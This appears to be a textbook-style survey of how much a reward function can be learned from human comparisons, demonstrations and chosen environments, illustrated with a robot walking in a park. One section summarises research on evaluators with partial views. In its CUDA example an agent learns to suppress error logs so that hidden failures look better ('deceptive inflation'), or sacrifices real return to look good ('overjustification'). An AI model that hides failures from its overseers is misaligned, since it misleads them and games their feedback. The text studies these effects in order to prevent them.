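### Why near-even comparisons help

A real evaluator only picks one of the two trajectories, so the analyst has to repeat each query to estimate p, the probability that the evaluator prefers the first. Drago and colleagues measure the quality of a set of queries by its index V, the smallest value of p(1 − p) among them. V is at most 0.25, when every comparison is even. Their upper bound on the number of answers needed is proportional to 1/V², so the most useful comparisons are between trajectories with nearly equal reward. The best basis consists of comparisons between each state-action pair and the next in order of reward.

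The standard-error formula supports this, although it implies a milder dependence, 1/V. Estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.38 takes 28 answers if the two trajectories are equally good, 100 if the gap is 2.5, and about 154,000 if it is 10. The paper calls the result counterintuitive, since one might expect clear preferences to be more informative, and suggests that it may reveal a limitation of the Bradley-Terry model for this task.

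The advice needs adjusting when rewards depend on features. The choice between A and C is closer to even than the choice between A and B, but A and B differ by twice as many steps, so an error in the estimated reward gap causes half as much error in the difference between the grass and gravel weights. After 100 answers, the standard error in that difference is about 0.23 using A and C, and 0.15 using A and B. If the analyst can scale the feature difference freely, the reward gap that gives the most precise estimate is about 2.4, where the evaluator picks the better walk 92% of the time.

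The analyst doesn't know in advance which comparisons are near-even. Drago and colleagues propose an algorithm that starts with all pairs of state-action pairs at a given step and queries each in turn. It drops a comparison once it almost certainly doesn't belong in a good basis, then uses the remaining queries on the basis it has found. The total number of answers is of the same order as if the analyst had known the best basis from the start.

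That number can still far exceed what people could provide. In simulations with three states, three actions and rewards between 0 and 5, the search alone took an average of about 191,000 rounds of questions at the strictest setting. The loosest setting took about 4,600 rounds and found a basis that was almost as good.

These results also assume that the analyst can construct any trajectory. To change only one step, the analyst might have to show the evaluator a robot that jumps from the gate to a far corner of the park and back. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore the cost of producing trajectories in the real environment and leave exploration to future work. If the evaluator judges only walks that the park allows, the answers won't show potential shaping, and some differences between rewards will remain unknown no matter how many comparisons the analyst collects.

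## Feedback from people who see or understand only part of a trajectory

The earlier sections assumed that evaluators know what happened in each trajectory. In practice, they may watch a video from one angle, read a log, or lack the expertise to follow what they see. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case where a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes believed the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

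The same thing can happen in the park. Walks A and D both begin with two steps on grass and one on gravel. A hedge then hides the last step, which lands on grass in A and in water in D, so the two walks look the same to the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that the last step was on grass and a 20% chance that it was in water. A's return is 1 and D's is −2.5, so the expected return is

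0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2.5) = 0.3.

Walk C, which is fully visible, has a return of 0. The evaluator therefore prefers D to C 57% of the time. An analyst who has the full recording but doesn't know about the hedge will conclude that D's return is 0.3 higher than C's, when it is actually 2.5 lower.

### What the evaluator's answers determine

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out how much an analyst could learn by taking the evaluator's limited view into account. They assume that people follow the Bradley-Terry model, but compare the returns they expect given what they saw. Two matrices describe the setting. (Bold type distinguishes matrices from walks.)

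The matrix **Γ** turns the list of rewards R into the returns G = **Γ**R. It has a row for each possible trajectory and a column for each state, and each entry counts the trajectory's visits to the state, with later visits discounted. When the reward depends only on the ground, **Γ** is the table of feature counts.

The belief matrix **B** turns returns into what the evaluator expects. It has a row for each possible observation and a column for each trajectory, and its entries are the evaluator's probabilities. The expected returns are **B**G. In the park, with walks B and C fully visible, the belief matrix is:

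| What the evaluator sees | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A walk that ends behind the hedge | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The kernel of **B** contains every change to the returns that leaves all the evaluator's expectations the same. The image of **Γ** contains every list of returns that some reward function can produce. Theorem 5.2 of Lang and colleagues states that another return function G̃ leads to the same choice probabilities as G if and only if

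G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ lies in both the kernel of **B** and the image of **Γ**. They call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity.

To prove this, suppose that G̃ and G lead to the same choice probabilities. As before, the probabilities determine the difference between the expected returns of any two observations. The expectations **B**G̃ and **B**G must therefore differ by the same number c for every observation. Each row of **B** adds up to 1, so adding c to every return also adds c to every expectation. It follows that **B**(G̃ − G − c) = 0, which means that G′ = G̃ − G − c lies in the kernel of **B**. It also lies in the image of **Γ**, because G̃, G and the constant can all be produced by rewards. (All trajectories in this setting have the same number of steps, so a fixed reward for every step produces any constant.)

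Conversely, adding a G′ from the kernel of **B** doesn't change any expectation, and adding c shifts them all equally, so the differences between them, and therefore the choice probabilities, stay the same.

### Recovering the return of a hidden walk

In the park, the kernel of **B** consists of the multiples of one change, which lowers A's return by 1 and raises D's by 4. The evaluator's expectation for the hidden walk stays the same, because 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0. This change would go undetected if every walk could have any return, but no weights on grass, gravel and water can produce it. The returns of B and C don't change, so the weights of grass and gravel can't change either. A contains no water, so its return must also stay the same, and the ambiguity is zero.

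We can also calculate D's return directly. A differs from C by one more step on grass and one fewer on gravel, just as C differs from B. The evaluator's answers show that C's return is 1 higher than B's, so A's is 1 higher than C's. The expectation of 0.3 then gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × G(D) = 0.3, so D's return is −2.5. We can therefore infer how the evaluator values the robot being in the water, even though they never saw it there.

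This works because grass appears in visible walks as well as behind the hedge. If A instead ended on moss, which is also worth 0.5 but appears nowhere else, the answers would determine only 0.8 times the weight of moss plus 0.2 times the weight of water. Lowering the weight of moss by 1 and raising the weight of water by 4 would change no answers, but it would raise D's return from −2.5 to 1.5 and make D the best of the four walks.

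Unlike potential shaping, this kind of ambiguity can change which policy is best. Lang and colleagues describe it as missing information about what the person wants.

Random errors in what the evaluator sees can be less harmful than a blind spot. Suppose there is no hedge, but a faulty camera shows A as D, or D as A, 20% of the time. If the evaluator knows this and considers both walks equally likely beforehand, they expect a return of 0.3 when they see A and −1.8 when they see D. The gap shrinks from 3.5 to 2.1, but the analyst can undo this by dividing by 0.6. Lang and colleagues prove a general version for evaluators who reason by Bayes' rule and consider every trajectory possible. Their result requires the matrix of observation probabilities to be invertible, a condition that can fail even if every trajectory has a different distribution of observations.

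### Hidden error messages

In the main example in the paper by Lang and colleagues, a software agent installs graphics drivers. It can then stop, try to install CUDA (Nvidia's toolkit for programming graphics chips) with normal logging, or try to install it with error messages suppressed. The evaluator sees only the log and dislikes hidden failures slightly more than visible ones, here by 1.

| What happens after the drivers are in place | True return | What the log shows about CUDA |
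|---|---|---|
| The agent stops | 1 | nothing |
| CUDA fails, error suppressed | −5 | nothing |
| CUDA fails, normal logging | −4 | an error |
| CUDA works, errors suppressed | 11 | success |
| CUDA works, normal logging | 11 | success |

Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. Normal logging then has an expected return of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and suppressing errors has an expected return of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, so the agent should use normal logging.

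Suppose that when the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 50% chance that it stopped. The evaluator then expects a return of −2, which is better than the −4 for a visible error. A naive learner, which assumes that the evaluator saw everything, estimates the value of suppressing errors as 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 and trains the agent to do it. It does so whenever the evaluator puts the probability of a hidden failure below 5/6.

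Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent's behaviour looks better to the evaluator partly because the evaluator overestimates it more. Too much suspicion causes a different problem. If CUDA works only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, for a return of 1. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure estimates the return at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with normal logging has an expected return of −2.5, so the naive learner prefers this even though the installation will probably fail, because the log shows that nothing is hidden. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the agent gives up true return to stop the evaluator from underestimating its behaviour.

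They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, and naive learning rejects a truly optimal policy for one that isn't, the learned policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the rejected one. The result also covers direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Does it help to model the evaluator's view?

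Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator. They compared the naive learner with an informed one that knew the belief matrix, and gave the exact choice probabilities to both. In a second task, the agent installs Python and can then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation produces no log message, so the lack of a message could mean that the installation worked or that the agent stopped. The agent can also ask for a detailed log, which the evaluator finds annoying. The table gives each learner's choice and, in brackets, the expected return it loses compared with the best option.

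| Task | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief on seeing a silent log | Naive learner | Informed learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% that the agent hid a failure | suppresses errors (0.5) | suppresses errors (0.5) |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% that the agent hid a failure | installs with normal logging (3.5) | stops (0) |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% that NumPy works | stops (2) | installs with default logging (0) |
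| NumPy | 50% | 10% that NumPy works | installs with a detailed log (0.5) | installs with default logging (0) |

The informed learner finds the best policy in all but the first of the four cases, where the feedback leaves the return ambiguous. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the feedback determines only a weighted average of the two returns. If the evaluator considers suppression and normal logging equally likely, returns of 14 with suppression and 8 without it fit the feedback as well as 11 and 11. With returns of 14 and 8, suppressing errors would be worth 4.5 and normal logging 2, so even a learner with the correct belief matrix could choose to hide failures.

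The second CUDA case has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its good result to luck. Only the two NumPy successes follow from the theory. In that task, stopping after Python and a silent success are the only two trajectories that share a log. The analyst learns what Python is worth by comparing a visible NumPy failure with Python to one without it. Adding this to the return of doing nothing gives the return of stopping after Python, and the analyst can then work out the value of a silent success from the evaluator's expectation for the silent log. The calculation has the same form as the one for the walk behind the hedge.

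### Believed features and true features

Few people could assign a probability to every possible sequence of states, so Lang and Forré replace the belief matrix with a simpler model in which the evaluator attributes a strength to each of a few features. The matrix **Λ** contains the true features of every trajectory, and **E** contains the features that the evaluator believes each observation has. If w is the vector of feature weights, the true returns are **Λ**w and the evaluator's judgements are **E**w. Lang and Forré assume for simplicity that the evaluator reports these judgements as numerical scores. The analyst may also know in advance that w belongs to some set V, which must be a linear subspace. For example, V could be the set of all weight vectors in which two particular features have equal weight.

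If another weight vector w̃ in V produces the same scores, then **E**(w̃ − w) = 0. The difference w̃ − w is then in the kernel of **E** and also in V, and it changes the true returns by **Λ**(w̃ − w). The ambiguity is therefore

**Λ**(ker **E** ∩ V),

meaning all the effects on true returns of those weight changes that V allows and the scores can't reveal. Lang and Forré call the model complete if these effects are all zero, so that the scores determine every return.

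By their completeness theorem, the model is complete if the true features of every trajectory lie in the span of the believed features of the observations that the evaluator judged. This is the earlier span condition with the evaluator's believed features of the judged examples in place of the true ones. When V contains all weight vectors, the condition is also necessary.

Evaluators can therefore be wrong about some examples as long as the analyst knows what they believed. Lang and Forré illustrate this with five pieces of code. The scores in the table use weights of −5 for a security vulnerability, −2 for syntax errors, 1 for simplicity and 3 for validity.

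| Code | Vulnerability (believed) | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Code 5 also contains a vulnerability, but the evaluator missed it. If the data consist of codes 2 to 5, the evaluator never believes that any code is vulnerable, so the data fit any weight on vulnerabilities, and a learned reward might even favour them. A naive analyst who knows that code 5 is vulnerable would conclude that vulnerabilities don't matter, because the code scored 3, which is what validity alone is worth.

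Adding code 1, where the evaluator noticed the problem, solves this. Comparing its score with that of code 5 shows that noticing a vulnerability lowers the evaluator's score by 5 points. The true return of code 5 is therefore −2. The same weight applies to a program too long for anyone to find its flaws, so judgements on cases that people can assess can determine the returns of cases they can't.

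The theorem assumes that the true features of every trajectory are known, so the analyst still needs another way to find vulnerabilities. The feedback shows how bad a vulnerability is, but not which programs have one. Evaluators must also recognise each kind of vulnerability that matters at least sometimes. Otherwise its weight stays undetermined however much code they judge, unless prior knowledge in V determines it.

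Comparisons, unlike scores, leave a constant undetermined. Lang and Forré show that this is harmless if the feature strengths have the same total for every trajectory and every observation, as they do when the features count steps and all walks have the same length. The codes in the table don't have this property.

### Assuming symmetries

Prior knowledge can make up for missing observations by shrinking V. In another example from Lang and Forré, the goal is to learn which stories a child called Alice enjoys. The features are rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Alice scores three stories, none of them scary, and her scores determine the other three weights, including −1 for moral lessons. If we assume that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, scariness must have a weight of 1. But this figure depends on the assumption, which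 we can't test with Alice's scores.

Assumptions about physical symmetry are often easier to defend. Lang and Forré describe a 2 × 2 grid with a button in one cell and a movable hand that can press it. The true reward is 1 for pressing when the hand is over the button. The evaluator looks at the grid from below and can't see how far up the hand and the button are. The hand and button can be in 16 combinations of positions, so even if we know that only pressing can earn a reward, we have 16 rewards to learn.

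Without a symmetry assumption, some of these rewards remain undetermined. For example, the evaluator considers an arrangement and its top-to-bottom mirror image equally likely, so adding 1 to the reward for pressing in the first and subtracting 1 in the second doesn't change any score. If we assume that rotating or reflecting the grid makes no difference to the evaluator, the two rewards must be equal, which rules out this change. Only three rewards remain, for a hand that is over the button, next to it or diagonally opposite. Lang and Forré show that the scores determine all three.

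A similar assumption would reduce the ambiguity in the CUDA example. If a successful installation is worth the same with or without error suppression, the returns of 14 and 8 are no longer possible. Some ambiguity remains, because a higher value for a hidden failure can be offset by a lower value for stopping early. If the evaluator considers these two outcomes equally likely, returns of −4 for stopping and 0 for a hidden failure fit the feedback as well as the true 1 and −5, and they still favour suppressing errors.

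### What if the belief model is wrong?

All these results assume that the analyst knows what the evaluator believed. For the walk behind the hedge, the table shows how the water weight inferred from the same answers changes with the analyst's assumptions about the evaluator.

| Assumed probability of water behind the hedge | Inferred return of D | Inferred weight of water |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −6 | −6.5 |
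| 20% (correct) | −2.5 | −3 |
| 40% | −0.75 | −1.25 |

All three versions fit the answers perfectly, so more comparisons of the same kind can't show which is right. If the robot used the last version, it would choose D over B, which has a return of −1, although D is much worse. Asking evaluators what they think happened behind the hedge would help, but they may not be able to state their beliefs accurately.

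Lang and colleagues prove that small enough errors in the belief matrix cause only small errors in the inferred returns, provided there is no ambiguity to begin with. Their bound on the errors in the returns is proportional to the error in the matrix, but the constant can be large when the observations barely distinguish some returns. In the park, D's return affects the evaluator's expectation with a weight of only 0.2, so an error in the assumed expectation causes an error five times as large in D's inferred return.

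As a relaxation, Lang and Forré propose that an analyst can replace the true belief model with one that covers it, meaning one that can reproduce every combination of true returns and evaluator's scores that the true model can. If the covering model is also complete, it leads to the correct returns. A model covers the true one if a single linear map translates its features into the evaluator's, for both the true features and the believed ones. The analyst doesn't need to know this map, only that it exists.

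They suggest using a large language model's internal activations as the features, since other research has found that such models represent many human concepts linearly. To get the believed features, one would give the model only what the evaluator saw, and perhaps also prompt it to think like a human evaluator or use an earlier, less capable version of it. One would then fit a reward that is linear in these activations and apply it to the activations for the full trajectories.

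Lang and Forré present this as a preliminary idea and didn't test it. The simplest version, in which the evaluator's only limitation is missing information, seems the most promising. One can train the reward model on exactly what the evaluator saw and later apply it to the full record. It is much less clear whether a prompt can make a model's internal activations reproduce a person's misunderstandings.

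A covering model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true model, and usually more if it has many extra features. For example, if the activations vary in 4,000 independent directions, the analyst needs at least 4,000 judged observations to determine every return, unless V rules out some of the directions. If the true model is incomplete because people never notice a certain flaw, no covering model can be complete either.

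### When the learner can't see everything

Sometimes it is the learning algorithm that observes only part of a trajectory. A chatbot, for example, observes what a user types but not what the user wants or believes. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that must estimate the hidden state at each step, using a model learned from data of how the state changes and what observations it produces. The learner then computes each trajectory's features from these estimates and fits a Bradley-Terry reward to people's comparisons.

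Their bound on the error in the reward weights has three parts. The first comes from the limited number of comparisons and shrinks as that number grows. The second comes from errors in the learner's model, which distort the features, and more comparisons don't remove it. The third is a bias from regularisation, a standard adjustment that keeps the calculation stable when the feature differences barely cover some directions.

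The second part could grow along a trajectory, because each update of the estimate adds a new error to those already there. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the total stays bounded if

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

Here κ_P measures how much the possible next states overlap for any two current states, and κ_Φ does the same for observations. Both range from 0 (no overlap for some pair of states) to 1 (identical distributions). The accumulated error is at most 1/(1 − α) times a one-step error term. With κ_P = 0.8 and κ_Φ = 0.5, α is 0.5, so the accumulated error is at most twice that term.

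This condition is demanding. Two robots in opposite corners of the park can't reach the same square in one step, so κ_P is 0 and α is at least 1, whatever the observations are. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the estimates may still be accurate in the park, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

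## What further information settles the reward of unseen states

Comparisons of dry walks can determine the weights of grass and gravel but not the weight of water. Suppose it rains and part of the gravel gets wet. No judged walk contains wet gravel, and its features are (0, 1, 0.2), so it counts as a step on gravel plus a fifth of a step in water. Its reward is

−0.5 + 0.2 × (weight of water),

which is −1.1 if water is worth −3 and +0.1 if water is worth +3. In the first case the robot should keep to the dry gravel, and in the second it should look for puddles.

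### Splitting an unseen state's features

We can split the features φ of any state in the same way as those of a new comparison, into a part φ_in inside the span of the judged feature differences and a perpendicular remainder φ_out. The reward is then

w · φ = w · φ_in + w · φ_out.

The answers determine the first term but not the second. If the evaluator has compared walk A with B and with E, the two parts for wet gravel are (0, 1, 0), which contributes −0.5 to the reward, and (0, 0, 0.2).

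This split matters more than whether anyone has seen the state. Dry gravel in a far corner has no remainder, so its reward is known. But if the evaluator has compared only A, B and C, ordinary gravel has a remainder of (0.5, 0.5, 0), so its reward is undetermined even though ordinary gravel appears in every judged walk.

A nonzero remainder is sometimes harmless. If every route to the shed crosses three squares of wet gravel, the unknown term is the same for all of them and does not affect their ranking. A bound on the unknown weight can also be enough to choose. If the weight of water is between −3 and +3, wet gravel is worth at most 0.1, so a step on grass is better for any weight in that range.

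When the remainder matters, feedback can help determine it by adding a new direction to the span, as a comparison of C with D would. An assumption can also help by ruling out some of the candidate weights, as the symmetry assumptions in the previous section do. Both require wetness to be on the list of features. If it isn't, wet gravel has the same features as dry gravel, and the calculation gives −0.5 with no sign that anything is missing. Someone would first have to teach the robot the feature, for example with feature traces.

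### Why one environment may not be enough

If the robot's surroundings allow no trajectory that would add the missing direction, the feedback has to come from another environment. This follows from the theorem of Larian and colleagues mentioned earlier, which says that some wrong weights can fit all possible feedback from one environment and still reverse a preference in another. To prove the theorem, let V₁ and V₂ be the spans of the feature differences that trajectories can produce in the two environments, and let w be the true weights, which apply in both. If V₂ contains a vector outside V₁, we can construct the wrong weights in four steps.

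1. Take a vector z that is in V₂ but not in V₁, and subtract the part of it that lies in V₁. The remainder u is not zero, and it is perpendicular to everything in V₁.
2. Since u · z = |u|² is positive, u is not perpendicular to everything in V₂. The true preferences in the second environment span V₂, because each pair of trajectories supplies its feature difference in one order or the other. So at least one true preference has a feature difference x with w · x ≥ 0 and u · x ≠ 0. If u · x is positive, replace u with −u.
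3. Choose a number ε greater than w · x / |u · x|. Then (w + εu) · x = w · x − ε|u · x|, which is negative, so the weights w + εu reverse this preference.
4. For any feature difference y in the first environment, u · y = 0, so (w + εu) · y = w · y. The new weights therefore give every answer there that the true weights give.

If the first park is dry and the second has a pond, u is (0, 0, 1), so ε is the amount added to the weight of water. As we have seen, any ε above 2.5 makes D look better than C.

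A robot with a reversed preference can still behave well. With ε = 3, water is worth 0, but the robot still chooses A, which has the highest return. With ε = 6, water is worth +3 and the robot chooses D. If actions have deterministic outcomes and all trajectories in the second environment start in the same state, there are always wrong weights that change the robot's choice. This is because some trajectory then differs from the best one in the direction u, and a large enough multiple of u or −u makes that trajectory look better.

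Environments with the same features can also differ in how much they reveal about the reward. Larian and colleagues sampled 200 layouts of a six-cell grid with two kinds of cell and calculated which weights were consistent with optimal behaviour in each. Some layouts left only a thin wedge of possible weights, and others a much larger one. In one pair, all the weights that fit the first layout also fit the second, but not the other way round. A teacher who used only the first layout would therefore convey a reward that works in both.

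### Choosing environments

Larian and colleagues' algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), chooses both the environments and the feedback to give in them. It first lists every distinct inequality that feedback in the training environments could provide. It then repeatedly picks the environment that offers the most inequalities not yet covered, until the chosen environments cover the whole list. Within those environments, it picks feedback by the same rule.

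For example, suppose a dry park can show that grass is better than gravel and worth more than zero. A second park can show that grass is better than gravel and gravel is better than water, and a third can show only that gravel is better than water. The algorithm picks the first two parks and skips the third.

The researchers evaluated HSCOT on 50 randomly generated 6 × 6 grids and on 50 layouts of a grid with lava, where the penalty was 8 for touching lava and 2 for standing next to it. They kept 10 of each 50 for testing. They compared HSCOT with teaching that used the same number of pieces of feedback, picked at random. On the test grids, robots taught with HSCOT matched the optimal return whichever type of feedback they received. On the test layouts with lava, they almost matched it. Random teaching led to larger losses of return in every case and covered only a small fraction of the inequalities.

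Random teaching used slightly more environments than HSCOT. With demonstrations, for instance, it used an average of 6.2, compared with 4.9 for HSCOT. HSCOT's advantage must therefore come from which environments and feedback it chose. Emergency stops were the weakest type of feedback. In the paper's map of all 50 lava layouts, they left an average loss of 0.188, while the other three types left none.

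HSCOT requires a teacher who knows the true weights and makes no errors, so a robot can't use it to decide where to ask for help. The test environments also came from the same generator as the training ones. If no training environment had contained lava, none of the inequalities would have involved lava, and HSCOT could have covered them all without revealing that lava is bad.

In two other 2026 papers, the learner has to choose the environments. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) propose a learner that first cycles through all the available environments to estimate the reward roughly, then asks for demonstrations in the environments that would reduce its uncertainty most. They prove a bound on the number of demonstrations needed, with a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available. *CRED*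 (2026) applies a similar idea to comparisons. It designs the environment along with the two trajectories, because the same comparison can be more informative in one environment than in another.

### Demonstrations in several environments

Learning a reward from several chosen environments goes back at least to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016). Their learner watches an agent that behaves optimally, and each state has its own reward. They distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity covers only the scale of the rewards and a constant added to all of them, neither of which affects the agent's behaviour in their setting. Experimental ambiguity arises because the agent's behaviour in the observed environment is consistent with several rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

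If the experimenter can build any environment, a short series of them removes the experimental ambiguity. The first stage is a knockout tournament. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. The agent's choice shows which state has the higher reward. Each round halves the candidates for the best state, and a second tournament finds the worst.

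In the second stage, the agent can stay in a state forever or accept a gamble that takes it permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the best state (grass) is worth 0.5, the worst (water) −3 and the current one (gravel) −0.5, the agent accepts the gamble when α is below about 0.29. The experimenter finds this threshold by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, for all the states at once. The procedure requires on the order of log(d/ε) environments for d states and an error of ε. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough, with seven for each of the two tournaments and seven for the gambles.

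Real experimenters can't make a robot jump between arbitrary places, so Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only add walls to a maze. Suppose an agent always walks to square x and passes through square y on the way. Square y may also be rewarding, or it may just be on the shortest path. The experimenter can find out by adding walls until x is 11 steps away and y only 4. If the agent now goes to y and stays there, y must be rewarding. With a discount factor of 0.8, and if all other squares are worth nothing, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ (about a fifth) as much as x.

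Their algorithm chooses each maze to remove as much volume as possible from the set of candidate rewards, assuming the least informative outcome. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid with one square worth 10, five worth 1, and the rest worth nothing. With a single maze, the largest error in any square's reward was above 5, even for the best of 100 mazes. After 25 mazes, the largest error was 0.27 with their algorithm and 0.97 with the better of two random methods.

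More demonstrations in a single environment don't settle the reward of unseen states. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the squared error in the reward weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. But they scale the error in each direction by how strongly the fit to the data depends on that direction, so errors in directions that the demonstrations can't reveal don't count.

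### When two experts are enough

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact test for whether a set of environments determines the reward. The experts share one reward function but act in different environments. Each expert gets a bonus for varying its actions, so it chooses better actions more often but sometimes chooses worse ones. Each pair of state and action has its own reward.

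A single expert's behaviour determines the reward except for one unknown number per state, which acts as a potential. With S states and two experts, there are 2S unknown potentials. Both experts share the same reward, which gives one linear equation per state-action pair. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank 2S − 1. The rank cannot reach 2S because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change either expert's behaviour.

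Suppose the robot can be at a gate or on a lawn, and can stay or move to the other place. The discount factor is 0.5. Moving always works in the first environment and works half the time in the second. The table shows how potentials g for the gate and l for the lawn change the rewards at the gate.

| Action at the gate | Change that the first expert can't reveal | Change that the second expert can't reveal |
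|---|---|---|
| Stay | −g/2 | −g/2 |
| Move | l/2 − g | (g + l)/4 − g |

The potentials must be the same in both environments, because otherwise the changes for staying would differ. The changes for moving are equal only if l/2 = (g + l)/4, which means g = l. The only change that neither expert can reveal is therefore adding the constant −g/2 to every reward. Two experts in the same environment can also be enough if their discount factors differ and the environment passes a similar rank test.

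Some ambiguity remains however many experts the analyst observes if the state includes a variable, such as the weather, that changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. A bonus for every sunny day raises the value of every action equally, so no expert would act differently because of it. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is then not identifiable, even if the experts live in different climates. Comparisons don't have this limitation, because an evaluator can compare a walk in the sun with the same walk in the rain.

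The unknown bonus is harmless as long as the robot can't influence the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a condition for when the observed environments are sufficient for a particular new one, which is that watching an expert in the new environment would not reduce the ambiguity further. They tested this in a 10 × 10 grid where wind pushes the agent. After observing four experts under different wind patterns, they recovered a reward function that was wrong but still produced optimal behaviour under a new pattern.

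### Asking about imagined trajectories

If no available environment contains the missing state, or if visiting it would be dangerous, a computer can generate a trajectory for people to judge. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a method called ReQueST that works in this way. It first trains a generative model on recordings of the environment, to learn what states look like and how actions change them. It then searches for a trajectory τ that maximises

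J(τ) + λ ln p(τ),

where J measures how useful the trajectory would be as a question, p is its probability under the generative model, and λ controls how realistic it has to be.

ReQueST uses four versions of J. The first favours trajectories for which several copies of the reward model give different predictions. The second favours high predicted reward, which exposes bad behaviour that the model wrongly rewards. The third favours low predicted reward, to collect examples of danger, and the fourth favours trajectories unlike those already judged. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, then ReQueST retrains the reward model and repeats the process.

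In one test with simulated users, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started in the corner far from the trap during training and near the trap in the final test. Methods that asked only about real trajectories almost never showed the trap to the user. They learned to recognise none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST, which asks about imagined trajectories, learned to recognise all of the unsafe states without visiting any states while learning the reward, and its agent never entered the trap. When the agent started in the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the other methods, and sometimes worse. Imagined trajectories therefore help mainly when the agent will later encounter states that its training doesn't reach.

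Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried ReQueST with real people. The agent had to collect apples on a platform without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the platform to provide recordings for the generative model. They spent another 10 hours watching generated clips and drawing a curve for each one to rate each moment. Training with ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, which needed more than 900 falls to learn to avoid the edge. Contractors' mistakes caused all the falls during ReQueST's training. But the resulting agent collected only two of the three apples on average, while the ordinary agent collected all three.

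### When the generator can't produce the relevant state

The method depends on what its generative model can produce. In the test with the trap, Reddy and colleagues set λ to zero, which let the computer place the agent anywhere. They designed the task so that the method should fail if every question had to continue realistically from the starting corner. In another test, the reward model had to recognise handwritten digits from 0 to 4 after training in an environment that contained only 5 to 9. ReQueST could generate questions about the missing digits because the researchers had trained its generative model on all ten.

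Setting λ to zero does not always work. In a car-racing game, unrealistic trajectories were hard to interpret, and the method worked best when its trajectories had to follow the learned model of the game.

A milder version of the problem arises when the generator produces some states only rarely. Rahtz and colleagues also tried simple labels instead of curves, using "good" only for the moment of eating an apple. Only about 10 of the 500 clips in the first round showed that moment, and the resulting agent barely managed to eat one apple. The curves worked better because people could also reward the agent for getting closer to an apple.

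Near misses can make up for a lack of recorded disasters in the same way. When Rahtz and colleagues removed all recordings with falls and repeated the whole procedure, the agent was about as safe as before. The contractors could still see it approach the edge and mark that as bad. But this requires a warning stage before the disaster. If a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor, the situation changes from safe to disastrous almost instantly, and there is no near miss to show.

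A generator can also depict a state incorrectly without anyone noticing. If its training data included no ponds and it depicts water as dark gravel, the evaluator will judge gravel. The robot would then learn that water is worth −0.5, and answers to further questions using the same images would confirm that value.

Recent methods use large pretrained models to produce the trajectories. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* has a language model design a list of reward features, then collects preferences between imagined trajectories described by those features. This worked substantially better than imagining trajectories as raw observations from the environment. Trajectories described only by features don't have to be possible in the park, so one could compare two that are identical except for a step in water. But if the language model leaves wetness off the list,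 its weight can't be learned from these comparisons.

*PRIMT* (2025) instead starts from a preferred trajectory and changes one key step to make it worse. A language model checks that the altered version is worse, and the reward model learns from the pair. Because the two trajectories are otherwise the same, the pair shows which step mattered. The check is only as reliable as the language model, however, so if the model wrongly rates wading as better, the pair teaches the robot to wade.

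### Verbal descriptions

A statement can give information about a feature that no trajectory contains. The table shows how three statements would narrow down the reward of wet gravel, if the weight of gravel is −0.5 and the analyst interprets the statements correctly.

| Statement | Weight of water | Reward of wet gravel |
|---|---|---|
| "Going into water is bad" | below 0 | below −0.5 |
| "Water is worse than gravel" | below −0.5 | below −0.6 |
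| "Water is six times as bad as gravel" | −3 | −1.1 |

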